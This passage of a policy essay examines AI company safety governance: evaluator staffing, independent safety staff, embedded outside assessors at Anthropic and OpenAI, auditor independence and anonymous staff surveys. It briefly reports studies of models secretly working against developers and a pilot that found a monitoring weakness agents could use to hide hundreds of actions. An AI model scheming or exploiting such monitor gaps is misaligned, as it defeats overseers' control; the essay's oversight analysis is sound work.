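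The question about time can be answered by comparing the person-days available with the person-days needed. Six people with ten working days before each launch have 60 person-days. If their own tests take 50, and the outside firm sends ten reports that each take two person-days to check, they need 70. In that case the move should not go ahead as planned, but keeping a seventh evaluator would close the gap.

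ONR also suggests "shadow working", in which the new arrangement runs alongside the old one before replacing it. At an AI company, the firm and the employees could test the same model separately and compare their findings. Paying for both would be expensive for one launch, but much cheaper than discovering after the switch that the firm misses problems.

The company could fix most of these problems by changing the contract or keeping more staff. But if the team would have nobody who can judge the firm's work, the company would have to hire or keep someone who can before going ahead, because a better contract would not help if nobody could tell whether the firm had met it.

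The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can stop a nuclear licensee from carrying out a bad reorganisation plan. California's and Illinois's AI laws give no regulator that power over AI companies, so someone inside the company would need the authority to refuse such a plan.

### Safety staff who do not depend on product leaders

A head of safety who reports to the person responsible for launches may soften a warning to protect the team's budget. One remedy is to have someone else, such as a board committee, decide the safety staff's pay, budget and dismissal. This should make people more willing to raise concerns and help those concerns reach the board without passing through executives who want to launch. ONR lists removing the head of safety from the board or executive team as a change that can deprive the board of independent, authoritative advice.

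A new reporting line is not enough to keep concerns coming. Boeing's managers kept some influence over the pay of staff who acted for the aviation regulator, and the central safety office that NASA created after Challenger lacked real authority.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, but the company's evaluators work for executives who also run research. The committee could set a minimum amount of computing power for safety tests each quarter, which would be easier to enforce than OpenAI's vague promise of 20% over four years. OpenAI could also require the committee's approval before dismissing any safety employee who had recently raised a concern.

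Such a rule would have helped when OpenAI fired the three safety researchers. Committee members could have read the confidential evidence and checked how OpenAI had treated other people who broke the same rules. The public would still have had to trust the committee, but would not have had to rely only on the managers whom the researchers had criticised.

Independent safety staff may cost more, because the company needs managers who understand the work but have no stake in the launch. They can also become isolated from the engineers. The company can reduce this risk by having evaluators sit with engineers every day while someone outside the product organisation decides the evaluators' pay and promotion. Engineers may still be less open with a colleague who reports to the board.

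### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In response, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. These evaluators could notice problems that staff had missed, and employees could tell them about concerns that managers had dismissed. The evaluators can't delay a launch, but the prospect of a critical public report may make the company more likely to act.

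Anthropic has gone further towards this. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. This rule is simple enough for employees to follow without asking a lawyer.

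OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
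| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so an evaluator who suspects that the company skipped a promised test may find that no assessor is responsible for looking into it. Transluce's second project, planned for early 2027, comes closest because it would cover how test results inform release decisions.

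The rules about conversations matter most for employees with concerns. OpenAI pre-approves a list of staff whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors also have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

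OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A rule against publishing unconfirmed remarks is also reasonable, since an employee may be mistaken, but OpenAI could keep that rule and still allow private conversations. An employee who is not on the list now has to tell the company before raising a serious doubt with the assessors, which defeats much of the purpose of having someone other than the company to tell.

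These rules are also for assessors, and employees need their own. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Mowshowitz reports that a research leader told staff the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. The terms OpenAI and the assessors announced in November set out whom assessors may talk to, but not what an employee can tell them without risking dismissal.

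Some evidence suggests that outside assessors notice problems. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week pilot in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The researchers found several new weaknesses in its monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. The pilot did not test whether employees tell assessors things they would not tell a manager.

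Companies worry that assessors will reveal secrets to rivals. Anthropic addresses this by withholding the design of its models and preventing METR's embedded team from sharing its work, even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. These limits protect secrets without restricting which employees can talk to the team.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both the individual members of the assessors' teams and the staff they can meet. Anthropic compares its own arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but banks do not choose their examiners.

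### Auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays

Someone other than the company could assign its auditors and pay them from a common fund. This should help when auditors judge a concern, because an auditor who does not need the company's next contract has less reason to play down a problem. It should also help warnings reach people outside the company. The best evidence is the Gujarat experiment, where a package of measures that included random assignment and central payment made pollution auditors report much more truthfully.

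In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for the most capable AI systems in general. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation as well as particular models. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

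The proposal would give auditors access to staff interviews, governance records and figures on how the company divides its computing power. An auditor with those figures could have checked whether OpenAI's Superalignment team was getting its share of computing power. But the levels measure how deeply auditors look, and a company could in principle buy a deep audit from a firm it had chosen for being agreeable. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

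Anthropic says that in the long term, funding for evaluations "should come from pooled or government sources", but for now it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Accenture has a lot to lose by offending Anthropic, even if its work is excellent. Changing who pays would not settle every doubt, however. METR uses its own funding, but critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

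California's legislature has passed two bills that could support a better system. SB 813 would set up a way to designate qualified assessors, and AB 1405 would create registration and independence rules for AI auditors. OpenAI endorsed both in September 2026, when they were on their way to the governor, according to Lehane (2026) in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. As Lehane describes them, neither bill would assign an auditor to a company at random.

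Repeat checks, which Gujarat also used, would probably catch an auditor who often softened findings but not one who buried a single important concern. If a second team rechecks each finding with a probability of 20%, it has about an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of ten softened findings (1 − 0.8^10), but only a 20% chance if there is just one. The second team should recheck everything that could have stopped a launch, and sample the rest.

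Random assignment is also difficult when few organisations can do the work. The best-qualified auditor may have advised the company before, and excluding it could leave only auditors who understand much less. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors form consortia to pool their expertise. A public body could also start by assigning auditors to simpler questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and how it answered its employees' concerns.

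### Asking staff and publishing the results

Unlike the number of reports, an anonymous survey can show whether people feel able to report a hazard. The Future of Life Institute's safety index includes a benchmark of 70% of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. That target is modest, since Boeing might have met it in 2016, the year it made the 737 MAX's software more dangerous. In Boeing's survey that year, 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure, so up to 71% did not, although the questions differ.

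A company-wide average can also hide a frightened team. If 90% of 1,960 other employees agree but only 40% of a 40-person safety team do, the company's figure is still 89%. The company should therefore report safety staff's results separately, as long as the group is large enough that individuals can't be identified.

Survey results can also mislead if the people who don't reply hold different views from those who do. Suppose 60 of 100 safety staff answer and 80% of them agree, but only half of the other 40 would have agreed. The published figure would be 80%, but the figure for all 100 would be 68%. An outside firm could run the survey to reassure staff that managers won't see their answers, and ask the same questions before and after a reorganisation. This would cost much less than embedding assessors.

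A survey by itself only measures fear, and BP's executives sought further cuts at Texas City even after consultants had found widespread fear there. Survey results should go to someone who can stop a cut, and the company should commit in advance to investigating any sharp fall in the figure.

Publishing what happened to earlier concerns could counter the belief that speaking up achieves nothing. The company could report how many concerns it received, how quickly it answered them, and how many led to a new test, a safeguard or a delay. It would also have to define "resolved", since a manager can close a concern without fixing anything. At Texas City, much of the recommended work was unfinished, so the number of completed repairs and other actions would have been more revealing than the number of investigations.

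Managers might discourage reports if a high number made the company look unsafe. To counter this, the company could tell staff that it occasionally plants harmless errors in its tests, then survey them anonymously about which errors they noticed, much as Probst and colleagues did with accidents. If staff noticed eight of ten planted errors but reported only three, managers could not treat the low number of reports as good news.
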